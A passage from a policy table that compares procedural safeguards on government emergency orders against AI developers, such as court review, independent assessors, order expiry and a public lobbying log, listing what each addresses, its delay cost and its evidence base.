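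| Court approval before an order | Political or mistaken shutdowns | Days to several weeks | Weak: untested for AI models |
| Court review after an order | Unlawful or retaliatory orders | None for the public unless a judge suspends the order; weeks to months for the developer | Moderate: some quick rulings, but courts disagreed about Anthropic |
| Independent assessors that developers do not choose | Reliance on developers' own claims | About 2 years to the first report under the FRONTIER Act's timetable | Moderate: one strong experiment, but on pollution |
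| Automatic expiry of emergency orders | Orders that outlast their evidence | None, if officials can renew the order in time | Weak: individual cases |
| Ban on using other laws | Officials avoiding the required procedure | None for orders under the act | Untested |
| Public log of contacts with developers | Hidden lobbying | Almost none | Strong that hidden contacts are common, weak that a log reduces influence |
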